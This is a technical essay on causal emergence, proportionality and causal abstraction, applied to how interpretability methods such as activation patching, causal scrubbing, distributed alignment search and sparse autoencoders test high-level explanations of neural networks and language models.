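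Hoel's side concedes in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) that overall effective information does not rise at the higher level under the distribution that actually occurs, although other measures of causation do. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) defends equal weights by arguing that it would be nonsensical to weight the positions of a light switch by the number of atoms involved. This is a fair point about how to experiment on a switch, but it means that the scores of 0.81 and 1 come from two different experiments, so they are not a like-for-like comparison of levels.

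The 2026 paper also revises the theory. Its new score is equivalent to the information divided by the maximum that a description with that many states could carry. Applying it to the four-state system gives these results.

| Description | Weights | Information | Maximum | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | ¼ each | 0.81 bits | 2 bits | 0.41 |
| Two states | ½ each | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |
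| Two states | ¾ and ¼ | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 0.81 |

The revised score rises even with consistent weights, as Hoel says it should. But the first and third rows contain the same amount of information. The score doubles because the merged description has a smaller maximum, so the description is more efficient. That is a good reason to prefer it as an explanation, but much weaker evidence that merging the states adds causal power.

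Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Any intervention that puts the system into the higher-level state M also puts it into the first, second or third lower-level state, so no intervention acts on the higher level alone. He thinks effective information shows when a coarse description is more useful for predicting or controlling a system, and that this would be a worthwhile result by itself.

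Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee raise the further problem in *Causal Emergence* (2022) that setting a merged state can be ambiguous. Hoel allows merging states that behave differently, in which case the effect of setting M depends on which state the experimenter happens to choose, and an average over the choices would hide this. The four-state system avoids the problem because its three merged states behave identically. Eberhardt and Lee also show that leaving out variables and merging states can give different results depending on which is done first.

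Effective information is hard to use for choosing a level in a language model. It gives every possible state equal weight, but activations can take an enormous range of values, so most of the weight would fall on combinations that no prompt produces. Weighting states by how often they occur in real use avoids this problem, but then merging states into a coarser description cannot raise the effective information.

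### Proportionality, stability and conditional irrelevance

Philosophers have proposed criteria that don't need a single score. Stephen Yablo introduced one of them, proportionality, in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. When Sophie pecks at a scarlet target, it seems better to say that she pecked because it was red than because it was scarlet. *Proportionality* (2021) explains that the second claim leaves out that other shades of red would also have made her peck.

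Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* makes the idea precise. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred with the first and without the second. Redness is part of scarletness because being scarlet is a more specific way of being red. A cause is proportional to its effect if none of its parts screens it off and it screens off anything more specific that it is part of. Scarletness is not proportional to Sophie's pecking, because redness screens it off. Having a colour is not proportional either, because a blue target would not have made her peck.

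In the prompt about Japan's capital, the exact vector of 4,096 numbers in the residual stream is like scarlet. It is too specific a cause if a rewording changes many of those numbers and the answer is still "Tokyo". "The prompt names a country" is too general, because naming France would give "Paris". "The prompt asks for the capital of Japan" is about right. But if we wanted to explain why the probability of "Tokyo" is 81% in one wording and 84% in another, the detailed numbers might be the proportional cause.

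Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, treats proportionality as a matter of degree. Among true causal claims about the same effect, he prefers those that more fully represent what the effect depends on. He revised his earlier definition because of a counterexample in which the cause has only two possible values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the two values match her behaviour perfectly, but they leave out how she responds to other reds and other colours. Activation patching between a single pair of prompts has the same weakness. Turning "Berlin" into "Paris" shows a real dependence, but not what would happen with Japan or with a prompt about currencies.

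A variable can also cover too much. Suppose that tickling Sophie or stimulating her brain would make her peck too. A single variable that is true whenever any of these happens would predict pecking perfectly. Woodward rejects this variable because an experimenter can change the target without tickling the bird, and can block one route with a blindfold while leaving the others open. Similarly, "whatever makes the model say Tokyo" might combine a question about Japan's capital with an instruction to copy the word "Tokyo". If these work through different components, combining them hides what would happen when one of them fails.

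A causal relationship is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. "The head raises the score for Tokyo by 2" is unstable because it is false for half of the prompts in the first example, whereas "The head raises the score by 2 when the task is to give the capital" holds for all of them. Adding Z made the relationship more stable, although only across the conditions tested. A lower-level explanation can sometimes be more stable than a higher-level one. If a misspelt country name breaks into unfamiliar tokens and the model answers wrongly, an explanation in terms of tokens may still hold when one in terms of countries fails.

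Woodward's third idea, conditional irrelevance, comes closest to a rule for when detail can be ignored. Low-level variables are conditionally irrelevant to an effect if they make a difference to it in general, but make no further difference once an intervention has fixed the high-level variables. For example, the output of the network that adds three numbers depends on each of the first two, but if their sum stays at 4, it makes no difference whether they are 1 and 3 or 2 and 2.

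Conditional irrelevance is a stronger condition than multiple realizability. It requires that every low-level variation compatible with the high-level state leave the effect unchanged, while multiple realizability only requires that more than one low-level state produce the same high-level state. To test for conditional irrelevance in a language model, a researcher could replace the activations that carry "Japan" with ones recorded from many other prompts about Japan. If the answer changes to "Kyoto" for some of them, the activations carry a relevant detail that the variable "country" omits.

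Woodward acknowledges that low-level details may rarely be completely irrelevant. *Autonomy generalised* builds on his account to allow partial autonomy, in which only some low-level details matter. Partial autonomy seems a more realistic standard for language models, where changes in wording often shift probabilities slightly without changing the answer.

### Whether all the causal work happens at the lowest level

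An old objection to higher-level causal explanations is that the lowest level fixes all causal structure and higher levels contribute nothing of their own. *Informational architecture across non-living and living collectives* summarises the position of the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, the objection's best-known advocate, in this way. The argument relies on what Yablo calls the exclusion principle: if other factors already guarantee an outcome, anything distinct from those factors is causally irrelevant to it. The activations and weights already guarantee the answer "Tokyo", so the model's having identified the task seems to be causally irrelevant to that answer.

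Yablo replies that the high-level state is not distinct in the relevant way. A crimson target is enough to make a pigeon peck if the bird has learned to peck at crimson, but nobody concludes that the target's redness made no difference. On this view, a whole and its parts do not compete as causes. A task representation would be part of the activations in the way that redness is part of crimson, so both could be causes.

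*Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, however, argues that attempts to save higher-level causes from exclusion should not rely on proportionality. But if this objection counts against explaining a model's behaviour by tasks, it also counts against explaining it by neurons. Neurons in a language model are themselves a high-level description of voltages in a chip, which are a high-level description of electrons. If only the lowest level has causal power, neurons have no more of it than task representations do.

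Woodward answers a more modest objection, that higher-level causes are real but the lowest level always explains at least as much. He argues that an explanation has to show what the outcome depends on, and that being able to derive the outcome in principle isn't enough. The physicist Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes how electrons behave, yet he said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity. The explanation came later, from a theory of the factors superconductivity depends on.

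This reply is weaker for neural networks than for superconductors, because anyone with the weights can run a language model after any intervention, whereas nobody can calculate a stock market from particle physics. We can therefore use the low-level description to work out what would have happened under each intervention, one at a time, but it doesn't show the pattern across the results.

We don't need to settle the dispute about causal power for practical purposes. Setting a high-level variable in a network always means setting some activations, and both sides should expect the same output when this is done, even though they disagree about what to call the cause.

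### Whether the question decides the level

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the most useful way to divide a network into parts depends on whether a researcher wants to control outputs, understand how a model generalises or detect deception. They reject the search for one true division. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without treating one of them as the real level, and a single step at one level can be a whole mechanism at the level below.

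Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, partly disagree. They think a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, namely the computations it learned, and argue this explanation is unique. A good explanation should match the network's activations layer by layer as well as its outputs. By that standard alone, few explanations would do better than a full list of the weights, so they also require an explanation to be a compression that helps people understand.

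The two positions can be reconciled. Woodward's criteria apply only after someone has chosen an effect to explain, and that choice depends on their interests. Whether a variable then meets the criteria depends on the network. For example, whether changes of wording affect the answer when the task and the country stay fixed is a factual matter, and a researcher can be wrong about it. The goals of the inquiry can therefore justify asking about tasks instead of neurons, but a proposed task variable must still meet the criteria.

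A question about a network's behaviour may have no high-level answer. Woodward allows that an outcome may depend on a great many low-level variables, with no coarser variable that makes them irrelevant. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the claim that people can understand the algorithms behind a network's ability to generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a conjecture, and they think the field's project is intractable if it is false. The principle might also hold for some behaviours and not others. For example, a model could retrieve capitals in two steps but respond to a stray hash sign through thousands of small, unrelated effects.

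## When a simple causal model is true of a network

A simple causal model is true of a network if interventions on the network have the effects that the simple model predicts. The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea precise. It extends Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance from the causes of a single effect to all the variables of a model at once.

### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced a very general version of the theory, which they call exact transformation. It uses two functions. The alignment map, $\tau$, translates a complete state of the network into values for the variables of the simple model. The other function, $\omega$, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model. The simple model $M$ is an exact transformation of the network $N$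 if, for every intervention $i$ that the researcher allows,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(M_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $N_i$ is the network after the intervention, and $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all the variables when the computation finishes. On the left side, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right side, we translate the intervention, apply it to the simple model and run that model. In the network that adds three numbers, we overwrite the neuron L3 on the left side and set S1 to 9 on the right. Both give an output of 14.

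Every allowed intervention on the simple model must also have a counterpart in the network, and $\omega$ must preserve order, which means that if one intervention on the network makes all the changes that another makes and more, the same must be true of their translations. Rubenstein and colleagues wrote the definition for models with random inputs, so they compare probability distributions. The version above, from Geiger and colleagues, compares single states because a network's input determines its activations.

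Total cholesterol is a high-level variable that fails the test. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but experiments with diets that changed it gave conflicting results. The current consensus is that one kind of cholesterol, LDL, raises the risk and another, HDL, lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so a model that contains only the total cannot predict both.

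*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls the requirement that total cholesterol violates the "abstract invariance condition". Two low-level values can share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects. Suppose one cheap insurance plan pays 90% of claims and another pays 10%. Then there is no single answer to what would happen if a customer had a cheap plan, which is the same ambiguity that Eberhardt and Lee found in merged states. Xia and Bareinboim resolve it by treating "cheap" as a random choice between the two plans. If the plans are equally common, this gives an approval rate of 50%, which is right on average but wrong for both plans.

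### Constructive abstraction

Exact transformation lets the researcher choose which interventions count and how to translate them. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that this is too permissive. Suppose X2 copies X1 in one model, and the two variables are unrelated in another. If the only intervention allowed on the first model is to set X1, and the only one allowed on the second is to set both variables to the same value, each model is an exact transformation of the other. X1 causes X2 only in the first model, but none of the allowed interventions can reveal this difference.

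Beckers and Halpern solve this by deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$. They describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the high-level variables include the number of votes in favour from each group. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes the group's total, so it counts as an intervention on that total. Setting just one vote to "yes" only rules out a total of zero, so it has no high-level counterpart. By the same reasoning, patching one neuron in a group that jointly encodes a variable doesn't correspond to any intervention on that variable.

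They expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice. The researcher sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and puts any left over into a group that the simple model ignores. For each of the other groups, a function translates the group's values into a value of its high-level variable. Together these functions determine $\tau$ and $\omega$, and the simple model is a constructive abstraction if it is an exact transformation under them.

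Geiger and colleagues prove that any such alignment amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and then merging values within each group. In the example of Sophie the pigeon, treating scarlet and crimson as "red" merges values.

### The same-or-different network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate the definition with a small network built by hand. Its task is a version of one that psychologists use to study abstract thought in infants and animals. Given two pairs of objects, the network must answer "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or differ within both pairs, and "no" otherwise.

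The obvious algorithm has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 does the same for A3 and A4. The answer C is 1, meaning "yes", if B1 equals B2.

The network also takes four inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and its first hidden layer has four neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

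The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $d_1 = h_1 + h_2$ is the size of the difference within the first pair, and $d_2 = h_3 + h_4$ is the size of the difference within the second. The four neurons of the second hidden layer compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_1 - d_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_2 - d_1)$, $d_1$ and $d_2$. The output neuron multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and adds them up, which gives

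$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,d_1 - 0.99\,d_2\big)$$

The network outputs "yes" if $y$ is zero and "no" if it is positive. The last two weights have to be negative because if they were +0.99, two pairs that both differ would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly output "no".

The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of this network under the following alignment.

| Algorithm | Network | Translation |
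|---|---|---|
| A1 to A4 | $x_1$ to $x_4$ | The same number |
| B1 | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | $h_3$ and $h_4$ | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | $y$ | 1 if $y$ is zero, otherwise 0 |
| – | Second hidden layer | Ignored |

We can check one intervention by starting from the input (1, 0, 1, 1). The first pair differs and the second matches, so $d_1 = 1$, $d_2 = 0$ and $y = 0.01$, which means "no". If we then replace $h_3$ and $h_4$ with their values from a run on the input (0, 0, 1, 0), which are 1 and 0, $d_2$ becomes 1. The second hidden layer becomes (0, 0, 1, 1), the weighted sum is −1.98, ReLU turns it into zero, and the answer changes to "yes".

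In the algorithm, the input (1, 0, 1, 1) gives B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0. The matching intervention sets B2 to 0, its value on the other input. This makes B1 and B2 equal, so C becomes 1. The network and the algorithm agree on the intermediate variables as well as the output, since the network's state after the swap translates to B1 = 0 and B2 = 0.

If the other input had been (0, 0, 0, 1), the inserted values would have been 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 0. The result would have been the same because the next layer uses only their sum. The algorithm can therefore omit which of the two neurons is active.

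Geiger and colleagues checked every such swap by computer for a larger hand-built network whose objects are three different shapes, and the network matched the algorithm every time. The network has 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to swap the neurons for either pair from one input into another, and 531,441 ways to swap the neurons for both pairs at once.

The agreement covers only the activations that some input can produce. No input can make $h_3$ and $h_4$ both 1, because one of the two subtractions always gives zero or less. If we force them both to 1, they are equal, so the rule in the table would translate them as "same". But the next layer receives $d_2 = 2$ and treats the pair as different. In the theory, the alignment map is undefined for such states. A valid abstraction can therefore fail to predict how a network behaves when it is forced into a state that no input produces.

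### Approximate abstraction

Trained networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers need a measure of how close the match is. Geiger and colleagues define a general one:

$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)),\ \mathrm{Run}(M_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

$\mathrm{Sim}$ compares the two results that exact transformation requires to be equal. $P$ is a probability distribution over interventions, and $\mathbb{S}$ is a statistic, such as the average, that combines the comparisons into one number. The researcher has to choose all three. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case in which $\mathrm{Sim}$ is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the average.

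Suppose a researcher studying the same-or-different network finds only half of the group that carries B2, and aligns B2 with $h_3$ alone. The table shows whether the network's output agrees with the algorithm after the researcher copies the value of $h_3$ from a source input into a base input. The table lists only the second pair of each input because the first pair doesn't affect the results.

| Source | Base (0, 0) | Base (1, 1) | Base (1, 0) | Base (0, 1) |
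|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | right | right | right | wrong |
| (1, 1) | right | right | right | wrong |
| (1, 0) | right | right | right | right |
| (0, 1) | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

The network gives the predicted output in 11 cases out of 16, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 69%. With $h_3$ and $h_4$ together, the accuracy would be 100%. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so a low score can mean that the alignment rather than the algorithm is wrong.

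A score of 69% is also less impressive than it looks, because swapping a neuron that had no effect on the output would score 50%. In half of the cases, the source and the base have the same relation in their second pair, so the answer should not change.

The score depends heavily on $P$. If the researcher used only sources whose second pair is (1, 0), $h_3$ alone would score 100%, but it would score 25% if that pair were always (0, 1).

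*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) proposes a measure that, as Geiger and colleagues describe it, takes the largest error over all interventions instead of the average. By this measure, aligning B2 with $h_3$ fails completely, because some swaps give the opposite of the answer the algorithm predicts. A worst-case measure makes sense if a single failure would be dangerous, but it could lead us to reject an explanation that works almost everywhere because of one odd input.

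Interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs, while constructive abstraction also requires the intermediate variables to match. If a network produced "yes" under every intervention, a simple model that always produced "yes" would score 100%, no matter how many invented steps it contained.

### Abstraction under translation

Constructive abstraction assumes that each high-level variable has its own neurons, which it shares with no other high-level variable. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, with minor technical exceptions, any abstraction that gives every high-level intervention a low-level counterpart must divide up the low-level variables in this way. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives counterexamples. In neural networks, the assumption often fails simply because one neuron can help represent several variables.

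Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

Each neuron mixes the two inputs. If we swap $y_1$ from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (1, 0), the two neurons contain 0.34 and −0.34. Undoing the rotation gives about 0.44 and −0.20, which are not possible inputs. The right procedure is to undo the rotation first, swap one of the recovered inputs, and then rotate back.

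A translation is a reversible change of variables like this one. It loses no information, so the translated network is the same causal system described in different terms. A simple model is an abstraction under translation if it is a constructive abstraction of some translated version of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as the definition of implementing an algorithm. For a network trained on the same-or-different task, the researchers trained a rotation that was enough to reveal the algorithm above.

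Other translations are harder to accept. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit with two intermediate variables. D1 compares the first pair of inputs. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Nothing in this circuit compares the second pair separately. But if we define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 when D1 equals D2 and 0 otherwise, then B2 always indicates whether the second pair matches. This change of variables is reversible, so the same-or-different algorithm is an abstraction of the circuit under translation.

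The drawback is that setting B1 to 1 requires fixing D1 at 1 and also rewriting the rule for D2 so that it depends only on the last two inputs. This changes how part of the circuit works, rather than just giving a variable a new value. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the strong intuition that such a circuit does not really carry out the algorithm.

Whether a simple causal model is true of a network depends on which translations between the two the researcher allows. In most work on language models, researchers allow only linear ones, such as rotations. If they allowed any translation, then under some mild assumptions every network would implement every algorithm that solves its task.

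### Patching, ablation and causal scrubbing

Geiger and colleagues show that several common interpretability methods amount to testing very small high-level models. Activation patching, for example, can test a three-variable chain in which the input affects a component and the component affects the output. If replacing the component's value with its value on another input always changes the output to what that other input would have produced, all of the input's influence on the output passes through that component.

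Ablation means disabling a component, for example by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. In the causal model for this test, the output has two causes, the input and a switch for whether the component is disabled. The hypothesis predicts how performance will suffer when it is. To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it, and the hypothesis predicts that the network will still do the task. Neither causal model has a variable for the information a component carries, so ablation can show that a component is necessary for a task without showing what the component does.

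Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 as a method for testing detailed hypotheses about what information each component carries. It replaces activations with ones from other inputs for which the hypothesis gives the same value. In the same-or-different network, for instance, it might replace $h_3$ and $h_4$ with activations from another input whose second pair also differs. It also replaces activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with ones from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, performance should not change.

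Interchange interventions usually change a high-level variable to test whether the output changes as predicted, while causal scrubbing keeps every high-level variable the same to test whether the output also stays the same. Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the high-level model only to select replacement inputs and never intervenes on it. They therefore classify scrubbing with ablation, where the switch indicates whether the network has been scrubbed.

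Because of this difference, a false hypothesis can pass scrubbing but fail under interchange interventions. Suppose someone claims that $h_1$ and $h_2$ store one copy of the entire input, that $h_3$ and $h_4$ store another, and that the network reads the first two inputs from the second copy and the last two from the first. This hypothesis predicts the right answer for every ordinary input. It also passes scrubbing, because only an identical input has the same value for "the entire input", so each activation is replaced with itself. But if we run the network on (1, 0, 1, 1) and replace $h_3$ and $h_4$ with their values from (1, 0, 1, 0), the hypothesis predicts that the answer will remain "no", and the network answers "yes".

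A hypothesis can also be a valid constructive abstraction but fail causal scrubbing. For example, a network might take in two numbers, $s$ and $r$, and have to output $s$. One component computes $P = s + r$, another stores $Q = r$, and the output is $P - Q$. The hypothesis that $P$ and $Q$ together carry $s$ is a valid constructive abstraction, and replacing both with their values from the same input always gives the predicted output. Causal scrubbing can take the two replacements from different inputs, provided that $s$ is the same in both. If $s$ is 2, it might take $P = 8$ from an input where $r$ is 6 and $Q = 1$ from one where $r$ is 1, and the output would be 7 instead of 2.

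Scrubbing rejects the hypothesis because the hypothesis omits the requirement that $P$ and $Q$ have the same value of $r$. The hypothesis is true of the pair, but false if the researcher means that each component's value of $r$ is irrelevant by itself. A researcher who means only the claim about the pair can treat $P$ and $Q$ as a single component, and the hypothesis then passes.

The two methods also count errors differently. Interchange intervention accuracy checks each output against the causal model's prediction for it, whereas causal scrubbing usually compares average performance before and after scrubbing. If scrubbing makes one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, the average stays the same.

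### Many valid levels

A simple model can pass all of these tests without being the best explanation, because other models of the same network may pass them too. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly going through it and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. One causal model of bubble sort includes every comparison. A second includes only the list after each pass, and a third only the original list and the sorted one. The second model is a valid abstraction of the first, and the third is a valid abstraction of the second.

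The third model is enough to predict which number will come first in the result, but it is equally true of any other correct sorting method. Predicting how many passes a list will need requires the second model.

Any network is an exact transformation of itself, so the full list of its neurons and weights is always a valid causal model of it. At the other extreme, a model that connects the inputs directly to the right answers is valid for any network that never makes a mistake. Rubenstein and colleagues say that they offer no criterion for choosing among a model's exact transformations.

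Researchers don't agree on which definition of abstraction suits which situation, as Lorenz and Tull (2026) report in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. They show that exact, constructive and interchange-based abstraction all fit into one mathematical framework. They also propose a stricter version, which requires each rule in the simple model to correspond to its own part of the detailed model, but leave open how often it applies in practice.

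In response, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements any algorithm that is an abstraction of it under translation, but they don't think every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour well. They think a good explanation should usually also predict what the network will do with new inputs. Suppose a child has learned the same-or-different task with shapes and faces, and our explanation is that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. We should expect the child to succeed with a pair of arrows too. If the child fails, the algorithm may still describe everything that happened with the shapes and faces, but its middle variable meant something narrower than "same".

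## Finding a high-level variable inside the network

To test a high-level model, a researcher has to guess which part of the network carries each of the model's variables. The natural first guess is a neuron or a group of neurons, but swapping neurons gives misleading results when each neuron mixes several quantities, as in the network that rotated its inputs by 20 degrees.

Suppose two neurons hold

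$$n_1 = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{u-v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and the rest of the network uses only $u$, which it recovers as $(n_1+n_2)/\sqrt{2}$. On the base input, $u$ and $v$ are both 1, so the neurons hold 1.41 and 0. On the source input, $u$ is −1, and we want to give the base run this value. The table shows the value of $u$ that the rest of the network receives after each swap.

| What we copy from the source | Source with $v = 1$ | Source with $v = -1$ |
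|---|---|---|
| The first neuron | 0 | −1 |
| The second neuron | 0 | 1 |
| The $u$ direction | −1 | −1 |

Swapping the first neuron works only if $v$ is −1 on the source input, although $v$ has no effect on the output. A researcher who didn't know about $v$ would think the neuron behaved erratically.

To swap along the $u$ direction, we take the difference between the two activations, keep only the part that lies along $u$, and add it to the base activation. If $\mathbf{h}_b$ and $\mathbf{h}_s$ are the activations on the base and source inputs, and $\mathbf{r} = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ is the direction of $u$, the new activation is

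$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_b + \mathbf{r}\,\mathbf{r}^{\top}(\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_b)$$

With either source, the neurons end up at 0 and −1.41, so $u$ is −1 and $v$ is still 1. Copying both neurons would also set $u$ to −1, but it would copy $v$ as well. Copying $v$ is harmless here, but it would ruin the experiment if the network used $v$ for a second variable.

### Distributed alignment search

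Nobody knows the right directions in a trained network beforehand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for learning these directions.

1. Propose a high-level model and choose a variable to look for.
2. Choose a site in the network, such as the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and a number of dimensions, $k$.
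3. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, perform the interchange intervention on the high-level model and record the output.
4. Start with a random rotation. Run the network on both inputs, rotate both activations at the site, copy $k$ of the rotated numbers from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Use gradient descent to adjust the rotation so that the recorded output becomes more likely, and repeat over many pairs. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed.
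6. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

The swap in step 4 uses the formula above with $k$ perpendicular directions instead of one, so a matrix $\mathbf{R}$ with $k$ columns replaces $\mathbf{r}$. The version in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) learns only those columns, not a full rotation.

A low score does not necessarily mean the high-level model is wrong. The model may be right for only some inputs, the site may be wrong, $k$ may be too small, or gradient descent may have stopped at a poor solution. Researchers therefore usually try several sites, values of $k$ and random starting points.

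Geiger and colleagues tried the method on small networks they had trained on the same-or-different task, with random vectors as the objects. They tested three high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The table shows the best interchange intervention accuracy for each model; chance is about 50%.

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each of the two pairs matches | 100% | 67% | 53% |
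| Whether the first pair matches | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 55% | 52% |

The network therefore represents the two comparisons in its first layer. Alignments with whole neurons did much worse on the first model. A search over groups of adjacent neurons reached 60%, and the neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. Better groups of neurons may exist, since the search did not cover every group. Trying them all would have taken an estimated 19 years, compared with eight minutes for DAS.

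Each score is the best of three runs, measured on the pairs used in training. The rotation could hardly have memorised those pairs, because a rotation of 16 neurons has only 120 adjustable angles and Geiger and colleagues trained it on 640,000 pairs. When they ran the search on untrained networks, it did no better than chance in small ones, but it could raise the score when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

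The directions could get a perfect score even if they carried the identities of both objects in a pair, rather than whether the objects match. Swapping them would still transfer whether the pair matches, because the network could make the comparison later. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by training a second rotation inside the first to find the identity of the first object. It scored 51%, so the network seems to have replaced the objects with the relation between them.

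The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned here to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found directions that scored 100% for the variable "the first word implies the second", but the second rotation recovered the identity of a word with up to 98% accuracy. BERT was storing the two words, and the implication between them was present only in the high-level model.

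### Learning how many dimensions to swap

The residual stream of a large model has thousands of dimensions, and running a separate search for every possible $k$ at every site would take far too long. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, solved this with a version called Boundless DAS, which learns $k$ along with the rotation. It copies each rotated dimension in part, using a weight between 0 and 1. For a single variable that occupies the first few dimensions, the weight of dimension $i$ is roughly

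$$m_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{b - i}{\beta}\right)$$

where $b$ is a boundary that gradient descent can move, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If $b$ is 3.5 and $\beta$ is 1, the third dimension has a weight of 0.62 and the fourth has a weight of 0.38. As training goes on, $\beta$ shrinks. At 0.1 the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, so the method is copying almost exactly three dimensions.

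Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023. Each prompt gave a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and then an item's price. Alpaca had to say yes only if the price was within the range, and it was right 85% of the time. One hypothesis was that it checks the price against the lower and upper limits separately. Another was that it computes the midpoint of the range and the price's distance from it. A third was that it represents the whole range as a single variable.

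The first hypothesis reached an interchange intervention accuracy of at least 85%, as high as Alpaca's own accuracy. The other two peaked at about 72%, compared with about 60% for random rotations. A model with only the lower-limit check also fitted well, which is consistent with the first hypothesis because that model is the same except that it leaves out one of the two variables.

Boundless DAS still searches one site at a time. *PLOT* (2026) first measures the effects of interventions on every high-level variable and at every candidate site. It then matches variables to sites jointly using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for pairing two collections with the least total mismatch.

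### Comparison with neurons and sparse autoencoders

A researcher can also keep the original dimensions of an activation and learn a mask that selects which ones to swap. Training the mask is much like training the rotation in DAS, except that each dimension is either swapped or not.

A mask can also select features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of dimensions. An SAE is a second network that expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. It learns this dictionary from ordinary text, without a high-level model, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one concept.

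*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared these options. One of its tasks is a multiple-choice question whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box. The high-level model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base input labels its choices A to D and the fourth is right, while the source input labels its choices W to Z and the second is right. Replacing the base's position with the source's should produce "B", and replacing the base's letter with the source's should produce "X". A second task uses facts about cities. Swapping the continent should change the answer to a question about the continent, but not to one about the country. The third task is addition. The carry is one in 17 + 25 and zero in 30 + 47, so replacing the first carry with the second should change the answer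 to 17 + 25 from 42 to 32.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 8B. In each cell, the first number is the average interchange intervention accuracy across layers, and the number in brackets is the accuracy at the best layer.

| Method | Position of right answer | Continent | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% (91%) | 75% (83%) | 54% (65%) |
| Mask on original dimensions | 66% (73%) | 68% (80%) | 47% (58%) |
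| Mask on SAE features | 58% (65%) | 64% (72%) | 38% (55%) |
| Swapping the whole vector | 46% (68%) | 53% (62%) | 35% (45%) |

DAS has an unfair advantage over SAEs because it learns its directions from the high-level model used in the test. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat its score as a target for methods without that help. It is fairer to compare the mask over SAE features with the mask over the original dimensions, since both get the same help in choosing units, and the SAE features did no better. This result is evidence against using SAEs to locate a variable that a researcher has already proposed, though they can still suggest variables that nobody has thought of. Mueller and colleagues used publicly available SAEs and did not tune any of the methods exhaustively, so better SAEs or more tuning might narrow the gap.

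Such scores are easier to judge against a baseline. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which proposes a rival to DAS, provides one by also swapping the same number of random directions.

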